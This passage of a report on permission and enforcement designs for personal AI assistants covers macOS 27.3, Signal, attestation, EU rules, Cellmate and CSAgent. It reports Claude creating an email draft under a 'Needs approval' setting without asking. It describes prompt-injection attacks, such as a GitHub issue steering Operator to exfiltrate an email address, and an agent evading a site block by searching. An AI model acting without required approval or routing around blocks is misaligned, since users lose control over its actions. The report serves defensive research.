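- **Formal specification:** 11 express permissions in a form with a precise meaning, such as information-flow labels or a typed rule language.
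- **Deterministic enforcement:** 12 check compliance with ordinary code or by asking the user.

They found no system that fully achieved all three. Their closest candidates were AC4A, which lacks a concrete formal basis, and PRUDENTIA, which asks the user too often. FORGE, which they list under all three headings, is another candidate. It uses a model to translate plain-language rules into a formal language, then enforces them with code. The combination therefore seems closer than their main finding suggests, but the weak point is now the model's translation of the user's words into a rule.

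None of the 21 systems had a formal proof that its enforcement code applies the rules correctly. Two had formal analyses of their architecture, but not of the program that runs. Michael and Roesner think proving the enforcement code correct is worth the effort because it is a small part of an assistant.

Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, among them IronCurtain, AC4A and GAAP. Two of the six allow this only between sessions, which is little help with an assistant that runs for weeks. Another two systems learn new rules from the user's decisions but provide no way to undo those rules. A user who once approved sending documents to an accountant might be unable to withdraw that approval after changing accountants.

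### Five commercial assistants

Between late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial products with new accounts. They granted each assistant a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account or a folder, and gave it tasks under every available setting. Then they withdrew the access and checked whether the assistant had lost it.

| Assistant | How it handled permission | Main problem |
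|---|---|---|
| Claude, chatbot | Offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission | Sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, desktop | Asked for access to folders | Users could not withdraw that access within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that required permission | Users could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser | Opened Gmail without asking |
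| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional model reviewer | The reviewer covered every tool in a session or none |

The Claude result is the most troubling because the product did not do what its setting said. With "Needs approval" selected for creating drafts, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the product had marked the request as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A user who chose that setting wanted to make the decision themselves, even though the inference may well have been correct and an unsent draft does little harm. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

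In Claude Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session from the app's history restored its folder access. The researchers found only two ways to end that access permanently: using an operating system restriction, if one was available, or uninstalling the app.

Michael and Roesner reproduced the Claude behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Their paper, which they were still updating in October, mentions no fix. The tests used Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released new models, so unrequested approvals may now be more or less common. Coding agents give their users more control than the chatbots did. According to Yan, Claude Code has "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules that the application enforces for particular commands, folders and websites.

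### macOS 27.3, click by click

Apple has redesigned the permissions that Mac assistants depend on most. One is Full Disk Access, which lets an app read nearly all of a user's files, including mail and messages. Apple warned in October that some developers used it in ways people didn't fully understand and that more autonomous AI agents would increase the danger, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*.

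The new procedure appeared in a test version of macOS 27.3 on 16 November. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what happens when a user wants to give an app access:

1. The user opens the Full Disk Access list in System Settings, clicks the plus button and finds the app on the disk. Earlier versions usually listed the app already, with a switch beside it.
2. The default button is "Choose Folders". If the user clicks it, they select particular protected folders, and the rest stay closed to the app.
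3. To give full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
4. macOS then lists the types of data that the app could reach, each with its own red "OK" button. The user has to click every one.
5. Only then can the user click "Turn On Full Disk Access", enter their password and confirm with "Modify Settings".

Afterwards, the app's entry in the settings carries a permanent warning sign. The menu bar also lists the apps with full access, according to Viticci (2026) in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*.

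macOS 27.3 also changes how users let one app control others. In macOS 27.2, a single switch let an app send email, edit contacts, record the screen and monitor the keyboard, among other things. The new version separates assistive technology for disabled users from automation. For automation, the user can choose which apps another app may control, such as Mail but not Messages (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). The user can also require an app to ask each time, and an indicator appears while one app controls another.

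The design applies the lesson from Android, where people skipped a list they could dismiss with one click. Here the narrow choice takes the least effort, and full access requires several deliberate steps. In case A, where a stranger's email asks for the user's tax return, an assistant with access only to a folder of photos couldn't open the return in Documents. But an assistant with control of Mail could forward an old message with the return attached, because choosing an app doesn't limit what the assistant does inside it.

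Two gaps reduce the benefit. Permissions that users granted before the update stay in force, so an assistant that already has full access keeps it until the user removes it. And an app cannot request specific folders from macOS or check which ones it was granted. It can only display instructions for the user to follow. Someone who doesn't know which folders an assistant needs may choose too few and get confusing errors, or give up and grant access to everything. Apple advises users in that situation to contact the developer.

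Developers and commentators were divided. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, called it "a very considered design" that gives people more control. Viticci had feared that Apple would remove full access and now thinks folder limits may encourage cautious people to try assistants from companies they don't entirely trust. He also somewhat sympathizes with the complaint that Apple's own Siri AI has comparable access without going through these screens.

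Tsai, who develops Mac apps, wants a read-only option that would let an app search files but not damage them. He also reports that macOS's permission system often malfunctions, with apps missing from the list even after the user has added them. Another developer, Kevin Grant, doubted that apps would handle every combination of granted and refused folders, or that users would understand the consequences of their choices. He would prefer the app to propose the combination it needs. Some early testers were annoyed that they couldn't dismiss the indicator for apps they had already approved, such as window managers. Users may soon give a warning that is always on the screen as little attention as they gave Android's lists.

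The update was still in testing in early December, and AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) predicted a final release later that month. On 7 December, Apple gave developers a release candidate, which becomes the public version if no further bugs turn up, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026). No one has yet measured which button ordinary users choose.

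### A three-month test

A field study could show whether any of these designs works for people in practice. Several hundred volunteers, each randomly assigned one permission design, would use the same assistant with their own accounts for three months. Every week, they would review a sample of the actions the assistant had taken or refused, with a full description of each, and say which they had wanted. Their answers would show how often each design allowed unwanted actions and how often it blocked wanted ones. The researchers would also record the minutes spent on permissions and compare the first week with the last to measure fatigue.

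Because real attacks are rare, the researchers would need to plant harmless ones with the volunteers' prior consent, such as an email that asks for a fake tax return. They would need about 385 planted requests per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a design that stops 60% of them and one that stops 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if each person received several requests, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. They should also ask the volunteers to withdraw some permissions and then check that the assistant has lost the access.

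Lower layers could reasonably rely on permissions that users set if one design still kept unwanted disclosures rare in the twelfth week and took users a minute or two a day. If users were by then approving nearly everything under every design, developers would have to choose narrow defaults for them and ask only about the few actions that nobody can undo.

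## Who controls the enforcing layer?

Developers who choose narrow defaults for their users also decide what their own products may do. Microsoft, Apple and Google each make an operating system and an assistant that runs on it. Their kernels can keep another company's assistant out of a folder, but the company that writes the kernel can make an exception for its own assistant. A guarantee enforced by the operating system therefore restricts the system's developer only as long as that developer respects it.

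### Signal's argument

Signal is a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can read its messages. A device has to decrypt a message to display it, and from then on the message's privacy depends on the operating system. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind Signal, and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari argued in their December 2025 talk *AI Agent, AI Spy* that assistants built into the operating system break this arrangement.

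An assistant that works across apps has to read what those apps contain. If the operating system takes a screenshot before Signal encrypts a message or after Signal decrypts one, the system has the text no matter how strong the encryption is. It may also keep that text with the user's financial and health data, so that a single breach exposes all of it. Tiwari and Whittaker compare the lost separation between apps and the operating system to the blood-brain barrier. No app can restore that separation alone, because every app runs on top of the operating system.

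Whittaker made the same point about outside attackers in January 2026. According to The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says*, she argued that encryption stops mattering once someone can hijack the assistant's context window, the text its model is currently working with. In an example reported by CyberInsider, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed control panels for Clawdbot, an assistant later renamed OpenClaw, on the internet. One of them held the credentials for linking a new device to its owner's Signal account, so anyone who found the panel could read the owner's messages. No operating system maker was involved in that failure.

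One objection is that Signal has always depended on the operating system, since a hostile version of Windows could have copied its messages at any time. Tiwari and Whittaker reply that operating systems used to be largely neutral but are now starting to observe and record their users as a normal function. Their argument is therefore more about routine practice than technical possibility. A product feature can copy messages openly on millions of computers, whereas secret copying would cause a scandal if discovered.

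### Recall and Signal's four demands

Microsoft announced such a feature, Recall, which takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the images in a searchable database, in May 2024. After a backlash, Microsoft delayed the launch, made Recall opt-in and required users to sign in with Windows Hello, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall will fail to capture Signal chats*. Users can also delete snapshots and choose which apps Recall captures, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has simply given us no other option*.

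Signal still considered its users' messages at risk, because Microsoft had given developers no dedicated way to keep an app out of Recall. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) describes a workaround in which the app marks its window with a flag meant for copy-protected films, so that Windows leaves the window blank in every screenshot. Signal turned this on by default on Windows 11, although it can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight. A contact who has turned it off may still have the conversation's messages in their own Recall database. The workaround also depends on Microsoft, because it works only while Windows keeps blanking windows that carry the flag.

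In their talk, Tiwari and Whittaker made four demands:

- Operating systems should let developers mark an app as sensitive, which would keep assistants out of it by default.
- Users should be able to grant or refuse an assistant access to each app separately.
- Companies should disclose in plain language what data their AI systems access, and how they use and protect it.
- Researchers who look for weaknesses in these systems should have encouragement and legal protection.

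Ordinary code could easily enforce the first demand, because the system only has to check a mark, not understand messages. The demand also has a precedent in Recall, which jlund notes already leaves out private browser windows by default. But the assistant would be less useful, because it couldn't look up where a friend had suggested meeting unless the user gave it access to Signal. Apple's macOS 27.3 partly meets the second demand by letting users choose which apps another app may control.

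In a submission to the European Commission, Apple (2026) agrees with Signal that encryption can't protect data from a process that has the decryption keys or privileged access to the data. But it concludes that the operating system must keep control, because no other layer can enforce safeguards across the whole device. It adds that an operating system's maker has an incentive to protect users that other developers lack. Apple does have such an incentive, since a scandal would hurt iPhone sales. However, a company with its own assistant also benefits from giving that assistant more data than rival assistants get.

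### Keeping data from the provider

Users would have to trust the provider less if it never received their data. Some designs do part of this in the application. GAAP, for example, withholds private values from the model's provider unless the user agrees. Running the model on the user's device goes further, because the model can process the text without sending it off the device.

But local processing doesn't determine what happens to the results. jlund points out that a local model could scan a user's files and build a profile for targeted advertising. The largest models also need more memory and computing power than a phone has, so Apple and Google send harder requests to data centres designed to keep even their operators from reading the requests. Apple's system is called Private Cloud Compute, and Google's is called Private AI Compute.

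Both rely on attestation to show the user's device which software a server is running. In Apple's system, a request goes roughly like this:

1. When a server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint m of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes m.
2. The hardware signs m together with a public encryption key that belongs to this server. Call the signature σ.
3. The user's device checks that σ comes from genuine hardware and looks for m in L, a public log of approved releases.
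4. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can open it.
5. The server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

The rule in steps 3 and 4 is deterministic. The device sends the request only if

valid(σ) and m ∈ L

If the hardware and the device work correctly, Apple can't secretly send a request to a server running an extra program that copies the request. Apple could put such a program into an official release, but that release would have to appear in the log, where outsiders could examine it.

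### What attestation leaves open

A matching fingerprint shows which software is running, but not whether it is free of bugs or does what its maker promises. Apple offers researchers an environment for inspecting its server software. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) counts this environment as design documentation until someone runs an experiment in it.

Attestation also doesn't cover what data the device sends. Private Cloud Compute's protections begin after the device has assembled the request, so the device could send the user's whole inbox when the task needed only one message, even if the server then deleted its copy as promised. Apple also supplies the software that assembles the request and checks the server, and a changed version of iOS could skip that check.

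Outside tools add further risks. Chung and Badhe note that Apple's system can produce reports of where requests went and what it passed to external tools. But users can export these reports only afterwards, and they don't show how long the recipient keeps the data. In case A, where a stranger asks by email for the user's tax return, a server could run exactly the approved software and still send the file if the model followed the emailed request.

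The hardware is another weak point. In 2025, academic researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could attach inexpensive equipment to its memory and defeat protections in widely used Intel and AMD processors. They sometimes extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would let an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. Outside hackers rarely have such access, but the data centre's operator, whom attestation is supposed to restrain, always does.

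Users therefore also need evidence about how the operator handles its machines. An independent examination of Private Cloud Compute covered the controls for provisioning (preparing servers for use). Chung and Badhe stress that the examination did not cover how the AI service behaves.

### An audit based on documents

Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, audited four features: Apple's programming interface for its on-device models, Private Cloud Compute, Google's AICore service for running Gemini Nano on Android, and Recall. They read 24 public sources, mostly the companies' own technical documentation, and rated each feature on five dimensions from 0 to 3. Level 1 requires only a broad control, such as a general permission, level 2 a control designed for the specific feature, and level 3 enforcement that tests have confirmed. They used "undetermined" when the sources were inconclusive.

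| Feature | Access to data and context | Limits between contexts | Memory and retention | Tools and outside connections | Accountability and user control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Google's AICore | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft's Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

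The first two columns matter most for a personal assistant. All four features had broad limits, such as which app or account could reach the data. None had documented limits tied to the task, such as a rule that an assistant preparing for a work meeting may not use the user's medical messages. Every entry in the fourth column is undetermined because the documents didn't show that users would get adequate notice when a feature used a tool or sent data elsewhere.

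Chung and Badhe assessed documentation rather than running systems. The features may have protections that the documentation omits, or may not work as described. The ratings also don't measure how private a feature is. Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical ratings, although Private Cloud Compute is supposed to delete each request and Recall exists to keep a record of the user's screen. Their retention ratings match because both had specific documented rules.

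A second Google employee rated the same features independently and agreed on 19 of 20 ratings, but 12 of the 20 were in columns where all four features scored the same. The two raters disagreed only on AICore's accountability, and the final table uses the rating less favourable to Google's product. The audit left out Private AI Compute, so it can't show whether Google's private cloud is better or worse documented than Apple's.

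The audit also assumes that the provider may be careless but won't deliberately steal data or forge evidence. It therefore supports Signal's complaint about broad access but doesn't test Signal's deepest worry, that the provider may abuse its position. Chung and Badhe add that the provider isn't the only party with power over a device. Even if every model runs locally, an abusive partner who shares a computer could search the assistant's history, and an employer can collect logs from a work laptop.

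### Europe's order to open Android

Apple's argument for keeping control conflicts with European competition law. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give other companies the same access to operating system features as their own services have. In *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, the European Commission (2026) announced binding measures for Google on 16 July. They cover 11 Android features that assistants need, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups:

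| Purpose | Google may require certification | Google may not require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | None | Home button, wake word |
| Learning the user's context | Data that apps store on the device, context-aware suggestions | Live microphone, camera, screen and speaker data |
| Acting for the user | Actions that apps declare, control of apps through the screen, system settings | None |
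| Using the device's resources | None | Google's on-device models, the assistant's own models, running in the background |

Google has until 1 August 2027 to implement almost all of this. It must publish the final certification terms by 1 May 2027, and each assistant must receive a decision within four weeks of an application.

The measures meet Signal's first demand only in part. Apps can choose whether to share their stored data and declared actions with assistants. For screen content, which includes Signal's messages after decryption, the Commission mentions the user's consent in its explanation but no choice for the app.

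Kleidermacher and Liderman, who run Android's security and privacy work, set out Google's objections in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026). They worry most about continuous hidden access to the microphone, camera and screen, because spyware makers want it and Google is not allowed to require certification for it. They also object to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification, since scammers are good at talking people into changing settings. They want Google and phone makers to make the final decision on certification, because outside bodies could otherwise approve an assistant without them.

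The Commission answers that users must consent to each kind of access and that EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply. Rivals will get live sensor data under the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google's own services. The Commission also allows certification for five of the most sensitive features. This partly addresses Apple's criticism, in its submission, that an April draft relied on consent alone. But consent is weak protection against scams, because people in permission experiments readily approve requests they don't need to approve.

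The third objection seems overstated. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certifications and chooses the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. *Keeping the Gate* makes the opposite complaint, that Google gets too much discretion over its competitors. To be certified, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which outsiders can't check the way they can check a technical permission. In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple decide which companies get access to its platform.

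Google has challenged the measures at the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Apple has gone further and withheld its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Chan (2026) reports both sides' positions in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. Apple said the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give any assistant direct access to user data without essential protections. The Commission replied that nothing in the law prevented the launch, and that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that the assistant was still unavailable on those devices on 1 July.

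Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent" to stand between other companies' assistants and the user's data. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* questions how much of the dispute is about security, since Apple is still launching Siri AI in the EU on the Mac, where other apps already have much wider access. The security case for an intermediary is nevertheless good. If an email took control of a rival assistant, Apple's agent could refuse to hand over the user's tax return. But Apple would also learn what users ask of its competitors and could make them slower or less capable. A sensible compromise would be for Apple to keep the intermediary, publish its rules and make Siri pass the same checks.

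### Evidence that would justify trust

A provider could earn trust by letting outsiders test the whole path that personal data takes. Chung and Badhe describe such a test but have not yet run it. An auditor hides one made-up word in work email that the assistant may use and another in personal email that it may not use. The auditor then asks for help with a work meeting and searches the assistant's output, memory, tool calls and logs for the word from the personal email. A similar test of deletion would look for traces of a deleted note in summaries, search indexes and stored inferences about the user.

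If testers found no failures in the 48 opportunities in Chung and Badhe's illustration, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Auditors would also have to repeat the tests after major updates, because a new version may collect more data or send it to new recipients.

Providers shouldn't choose their own auditors. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, and one of the firm's senior vice presidents later signed Kleidermacher and Liderman's post about the Commission's measures. A review by a firm with no ties to Google would be more convincing, though the signature doesn't discredit NCC Group's review. Legal protection for independent researchers, which Tiwari and Whittaker demand, would make independent reviews easier.

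Testing cannot rule out a later update that targets one person. The provider could make such an update detectable by listing every release of its phone software in a public log, as Apple does for its private cloud servers, and having phones install only releases in that log. Outsiders would also need the source code to build the release themselves and confirm that it matches the one on users' phones.

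## What makes the guarantees hard to build

A provider that publishes its code and submits to outside audits still has to build the enforcement. This is difficult because an assistant can often get a forbidden result by an unchecked route, and because people's existing data, applications and devices predate such checks.

### Clicks and commands that carry no meaning

CaMeL, FIDES and declared app actions apply their rules to calls with a name and arguments, such as "send mail" with a recipient. An assistant that operates the screen makes calls like `click(246, 1023)` instead. That click may open an email or delete it, depending on the page and the screen resolution. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *ceLLMate* that a rule about such coordinates would make no sense.

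Blocking one of the assistant's tools doesn't help much, because the assistant may be able to reach the same data another way. In an attack on OpenAI's browser agent Operator, the attacker planted instructions in a GitHub issue for the agent to copy the user's private email address from the forum Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and send it to the attacker. When Meng and colleagues forbade another browser agent to navigate to Hacker News, it could still get there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

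A command line creates the same problem. A rule against `rm`, the usual Unix command for deleting files, doesn't cover a Python script that deletes the same files, because the runtime receives only something like `python tidy.py`. Broad permissions for the terminal program make this worse. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) explains that macOS attributes each process to a responsible app, so if Terminal has Full Disk Access, a script that an assistant runs there normally has it too.

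For scripts, the best remedy is a sandbox in the kernel, which FLOWSH uses to check the files a command opens and the connections it makes. But the kernel can't determine what action an encrypted request will trigger on a website, so assistants that work through the screen need a different check.

### Cellmate checks the request behind the click

Meng and colleagues built Cellmate, a browser extension that checks the network requests that clicks cause. An agent can reach a button in many ways, but adding a login key to an account on GitLab, a site for managing code, always ends in the same kind of request to the same address. Cellmate relies on an "agent sitemap", a list that translates a website's requests into actions such as "view cart" and "place order". The website's developers would ideally write this list, along with a set of policies for those actions. A purchase then works like this:

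1. The user asks the agent to view their Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50.
2. A language model reads only this request and the available policies. It selects the narrowest policies that are enough for the task.
3. The user confirms or corrects the selection, which then stays fixed until the user changes it.
4. The agent clicks through the site. The extension intercepts each request, looks up the action, and allows or blocks it.
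5. Before the order goes out, the extension compares the total with the limit.

In step 5, the extension has to read the total from the checkout page, because Amazon's order request doesn't contain it, and make sure the total is current. It also has to count orders, because otherwise an attacker could place two orders of $49 each.

The researchers tested Cellmate's enforcement by assuming an attacker already fully controlled the agent. They wrote 12 attack scripts with goals such as deleting GitLab projects or adding the attacker's login key. The user's task required only reading and writing issues, and Cellmate blocked all 12.

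Choosing the policy is less certain. On 209 shopping, travel and coding-site tasks, each of three models selected exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category. On 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a price limit, the models got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. In step 3, the user has to catch the remaining mistakes.

All 12 attacks needed an action that the policy forbade. Cellmate can't prevent misuse of an allowed action, so an agent permitted to comment on issues could put a secret into a comment. In case B, where the assistant gives a buyer the seller's home address, the reply would count as an ordinary message. Cellmate also doesn't check WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates.

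Someone also has to write the sitemaps. If a shop such as Amazon refuses, outsiders could maintain them instead, as volunteers maintain lists for ad blockers.

### Context spaces look up the function behind the button

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that analyzes an app's code to determine what a click does and writes rules based on the results. Most of this work happens before anyone uses the assistant. A language model searches the app's source code for the functions that run when someone taps a button, and another tool traces what each function does. A model then writes rules for each function and each purpose a user might have. The resulting file is called the app's context space.

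When the assistant taps the screen, CSAgent finds the button at that position in the phone's description of the screen and looks up its function. If the button deletes a file, the rule depends on what the user asked for. If they wanted to clean up temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough. If they wanted to delete a particular file, their request must mention it. A model works out the purpose from the user's request, and ordinary code checks the rule.

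On the AgentDojo benchmark, CSAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.0%. In another test, users' requests were paired with actions that didn't fit them. CSAgent let through 0.1% of these actions on the command line and 1.2% in Android apps, because some of the generated rules were incomplete. After a round of corrections it blocked them all, though this is weaker evidence if the corrections were based on the same tests.

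To analyse an app's buttons, CSAgent needs the app's source code, which outside developers often can't get. Gong and colleagues also expect CSAgent to work less well on websites, which vary more than apps do. Cellmate suits websites better because it needs only their requests.

### Most data has no labels

Information-flow rules require labels, and almost nothing in a person's mailbox or folders has them. A runtime can guess some labels from the source, for instance by listing an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but a tax return in the Documents folder has no such list. If the runtime treats unlabelled files as private, it has to ask before sharing any of them, and if it treats them as shareable, it protects none of them. A model could assign the labels, but if it mislabelled 1% of a 50,000-message mailbox, the user would have 500 mislabelled messages and no way of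 knowing which they were.

CSAgent's results on AgentDojo suggest that coarse trust labels reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. Gong and colleagues labeled local files and calendars as trusted, and email and web pages as untrusted. During attacks, the protected agent completed 35.5% of the users' tasks, compared with 53.8% for the unprotected one. On the Slack tasks, completion fell from 64.8% to 18.1%. The main reason was that many tasks depended on information from sources labeled untrusted.

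In this test, a blocked action ended the task, with no chance to ask the user. Gong and colleagues think finer labels would help. Some of those labels would have to be stricter, because a stranger can put text into a source that this scheme trusts by sending a calendar invitation.

### Labels spread

Suppose the user asks for a summary of ten emails to send to a colleague, Ana. Nine are about a project, and Ana may read them. The tenth is from the user's doctor, and only the user may read it. A summary's permitted readers are the people who may read every source:

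R(summary) = {user, Ana} ∩ … ∩ {user, Ana} ∩ {user} = {user}

The runtime therefore blocks the message to Ana, even if the summary never mentions the doctor. Finding no medical words in the summary wouldn't make it safe to lift the restriction, because "not free on Thursday morning" may come from the doctor's email. If the assistant saves the summary to memory and reads it during the next job, the restriction spreads to that job's results.

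A few confidential items can restrict most results. If a fraction q of all items is confidential and a job reads n items at random, the chance that its result stays unrestricted is (1 − q)^n. If one item in 100 is confidential, that chance is 37% for a job that reads 100 items and below 1% for a job that reads 500. An assistant that searches a year of mail would have to ask the user before sharing almost anything it finds.

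The best remedy is to keep sources apart for as long as possible. The runtime can make ten separate summaries, each with its own label, and send Ana nine of them. It can also label each note in the assistant's memory separately and load only the notes a job needs.

This doesn't work if the user wants one answer drawn from all ten emails, such as a date that suits everyone. A policy could let the doctor's email contribute only a yes or no for each date, which limits the leak but doesn't eliminate it. Otherwise, the user has to read the finished text and decide whether Ana may see it.

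### Older applications expect broad access

Many desktop applications were written when a program could open any file its user could. Apple has been narrowing that access for years. Since macOS 10.15, apps have needed the user's consent to open files in folders such as Documents and Downloads, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Apps that run in Apple's sandbox also keep their own data in a protected folder called a container.

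Firefox, Chrome and many other apps don't use that sandbox. They keep their data in the Application Support folder, which other programs run by the same user could traditionally read. Browser data includes cookies that keep the user logged in to websites, so an assistant that copied them might be able to use those accounts.

macOS 27 extends container protection to a few of these apps. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) lists eight: Discord, four browsers (Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox) and three cryptocurrency wallets. For each app, a rule specifies the protected folder and the signatures of the programs that may open it. Some subfolders stay open, including ones that other programs use to communicate with the browser.

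Protecting only a list of selected apps leaves gaps. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a user who found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. The protection also appears to require macOS 27, which, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), doesn't run on Intel Macs.

The new rules also break legitimate uses. Some people who edit files in Firefox's folder by hand complained that they no longer could. Users can still allow access in the system settings, but it takes some effort. For example, BrowserFairy, a browser launcher, tells its users to turn on a separate switch for each browser.

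macOS 27 has also stopped asking users whether one developer's app may open another developer's container. It refuses by default, and the user has to find the setting. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains why this confuses older software. macOS still gives the app a normal-looking folder location, and the refusal comes only when the app tries to read a file, where it looks as if the file were missing. A backup program may skip the data without telling anyone.

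In *Accessing preferences in another app's sandbox*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reports that a test version of macOS 27 blocked an installer from changing a screen saver's settings. An Apple engineer saw no reasonable way to restore the old method and suggested keeping the settings elsewhere. One location that worked was a folder shared by all users of the Mac, so a rule meant to protect data left this file less protected than before.

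Developers can avoid some of these problems by redesigning their apps, but this can take years. Mozilla opened a task to look into moving Firefox's data into a protected container after macOS 15 made this possible, and the task is still open.

For jobs that involve a few files, the best remedy is the Open dialog. A separate system process displays the files, and the app can open only the one the user picks, so a user could give an assistant one tax return without giving it access to the whole folder. Picking files by hand doesn't suit a job that runs overnight on thousands of them. An assistant that controls the mouse might also pick the file itself, unless the system can distinguish its clicks from the user's.

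### One task on several devices

An operating system can enforce its rules only on its own machine, but a single task may involve several. In September 2026, Rabbit, maker of the r1 handheld, released OS3, an assistant system that runs in Rabbit's cloud. One account can connect up to five devices, including Windows, Mac and Linux computers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Rabbit's new OS lives in the cloud and borrows your laptop*). The user states a goal in a chat, OS3 picks a device, and a program on that device opens files, operates apps or runs code.

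Suppose a user texts OS3 from a phone and asks it to send their accountant a tax return stored on the user's laptop. Rabbit's *privacy policy* (2026) shows that this can involve several companies. The text reaches Rabbit through a messaging company called Photon, and Rabbit passes it to the company whose model the user has chosen. If the model determines that the file's contents are needed, the program on the laptop reads the file and sends the contents through Rabbit's servers to the model company. OS3 might then use a mail program on a second computer to send the return.

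The laptop can check whether Rabbit's program may open the Documents folder, and the second computer can check whether the program may use the mail program. Neither can easily enforce a rule that a particular file may go only to the accountant, because operating systems have no common format for passing on such a rule. Rabbit requires the user to confirm sensitive actions, but Pogorelec notes that it didn't list which actions count as sensitive.

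Withdrawing access is difficult too. Rabbit doesn't keep a copy of the file, but excerpts may remain in the conversation history, the assistant's memory or logs. If the user later revokes OS3's access to the laptop's Documents folder, the assistant may still be able to use those excerpts in jobs on the other devices.

The simplest remedy is to keep each job on one device. The laptop could email the tax return from its own mail program and report back only that it had sent the message. If a file has to move between devices, the laptop could encrypt it for the second computer and attach a sticky policy that names the permitted recipients. Rabbit's servers could then forward the file without being able to read it.

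Competing companies would have to agree on a format for such policies. The encryption would also prevent a cloud model from reading the file, so an assistant that relies on one could send a tax return but not summarise it.

### What the protection costs

Checks take time, and some of them send extra text through a model, which costs money. Meng and colleagues and Gong and colleagues measured these costs:

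| System | Test | Added delay | Extra model text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellmate | 11 page visits on GitLab | 7% to 15%, depending on the sitemap's length | Not measured |
| CSAgent | Command-line tasks | Under 5% | 200% |
| CSAgent | AgentDojo | 48% | 34% |
| CSAgent | Android apps | Under 5% | 7% |

Cellmate added one to two seconds to a 14-second sequence. A user would hardly notice this, because the model usually takes much longer to decide what to click. Gong and colleagues report an average delay of 6.83% for CSAgent, but the simple average of the three tests is at least 16%. CSAgent also completed 9.3% fewer tasks on average, with the largest loss on AgentDojo.

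Preparing rules in advance nevertheless slowed the agent less than writing them during the task. Gong and colleagues compared CSAgent with an agent that used a model to write and check rules before every action. On AgentDojo, that agent took about twice as long as an unprotected one, and 4.8% of attacks still succeeded. Prepared rules are also easier to review, because a model's rules can vary each time it writes them. When Gong and colleagues had a model write rules for the same function several times, the results had an average similarity of only 0.76, where 1 means identical.

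Most of the developer's work goes into writing and updating the rules. Meng and colleagues wrote sitemap entries for 51 GitLab functions by hand. CSAgent's context spaces averaged 13 policies per application on AgentDojo and 150 on Android. Developers have to update these rules when an application changes. Even a redesigned checkout page could break a spending limit if the extension can no longer find the total.

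### Which obstacles will remain

Developers can remove many of these obstacles by writing sitemaps, moving old applications into containers and agreeing on a format for labels that cross between devices. Coordination may take longer than the programming. Meng and colleagues note that it took about two decades to get most websites to adopt TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, and adopting TLS didn't require websites to describe what every button does.

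Label spread will remain because people want assistants to combine information from many sources. Separate summaries and better labels can reduce unnecessary restrictions, but a meeting date that suits everyone still has to depend on everyone's calendar. Misuse of allowed actions will also remain, because an assistant that answers buyers has to let their messages influence its replies, and no list of requests can determine in advance what each reply should contain.

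Broad access is partly an old habit that developers can change and partly a real need, because an assistant's job changes with every request.
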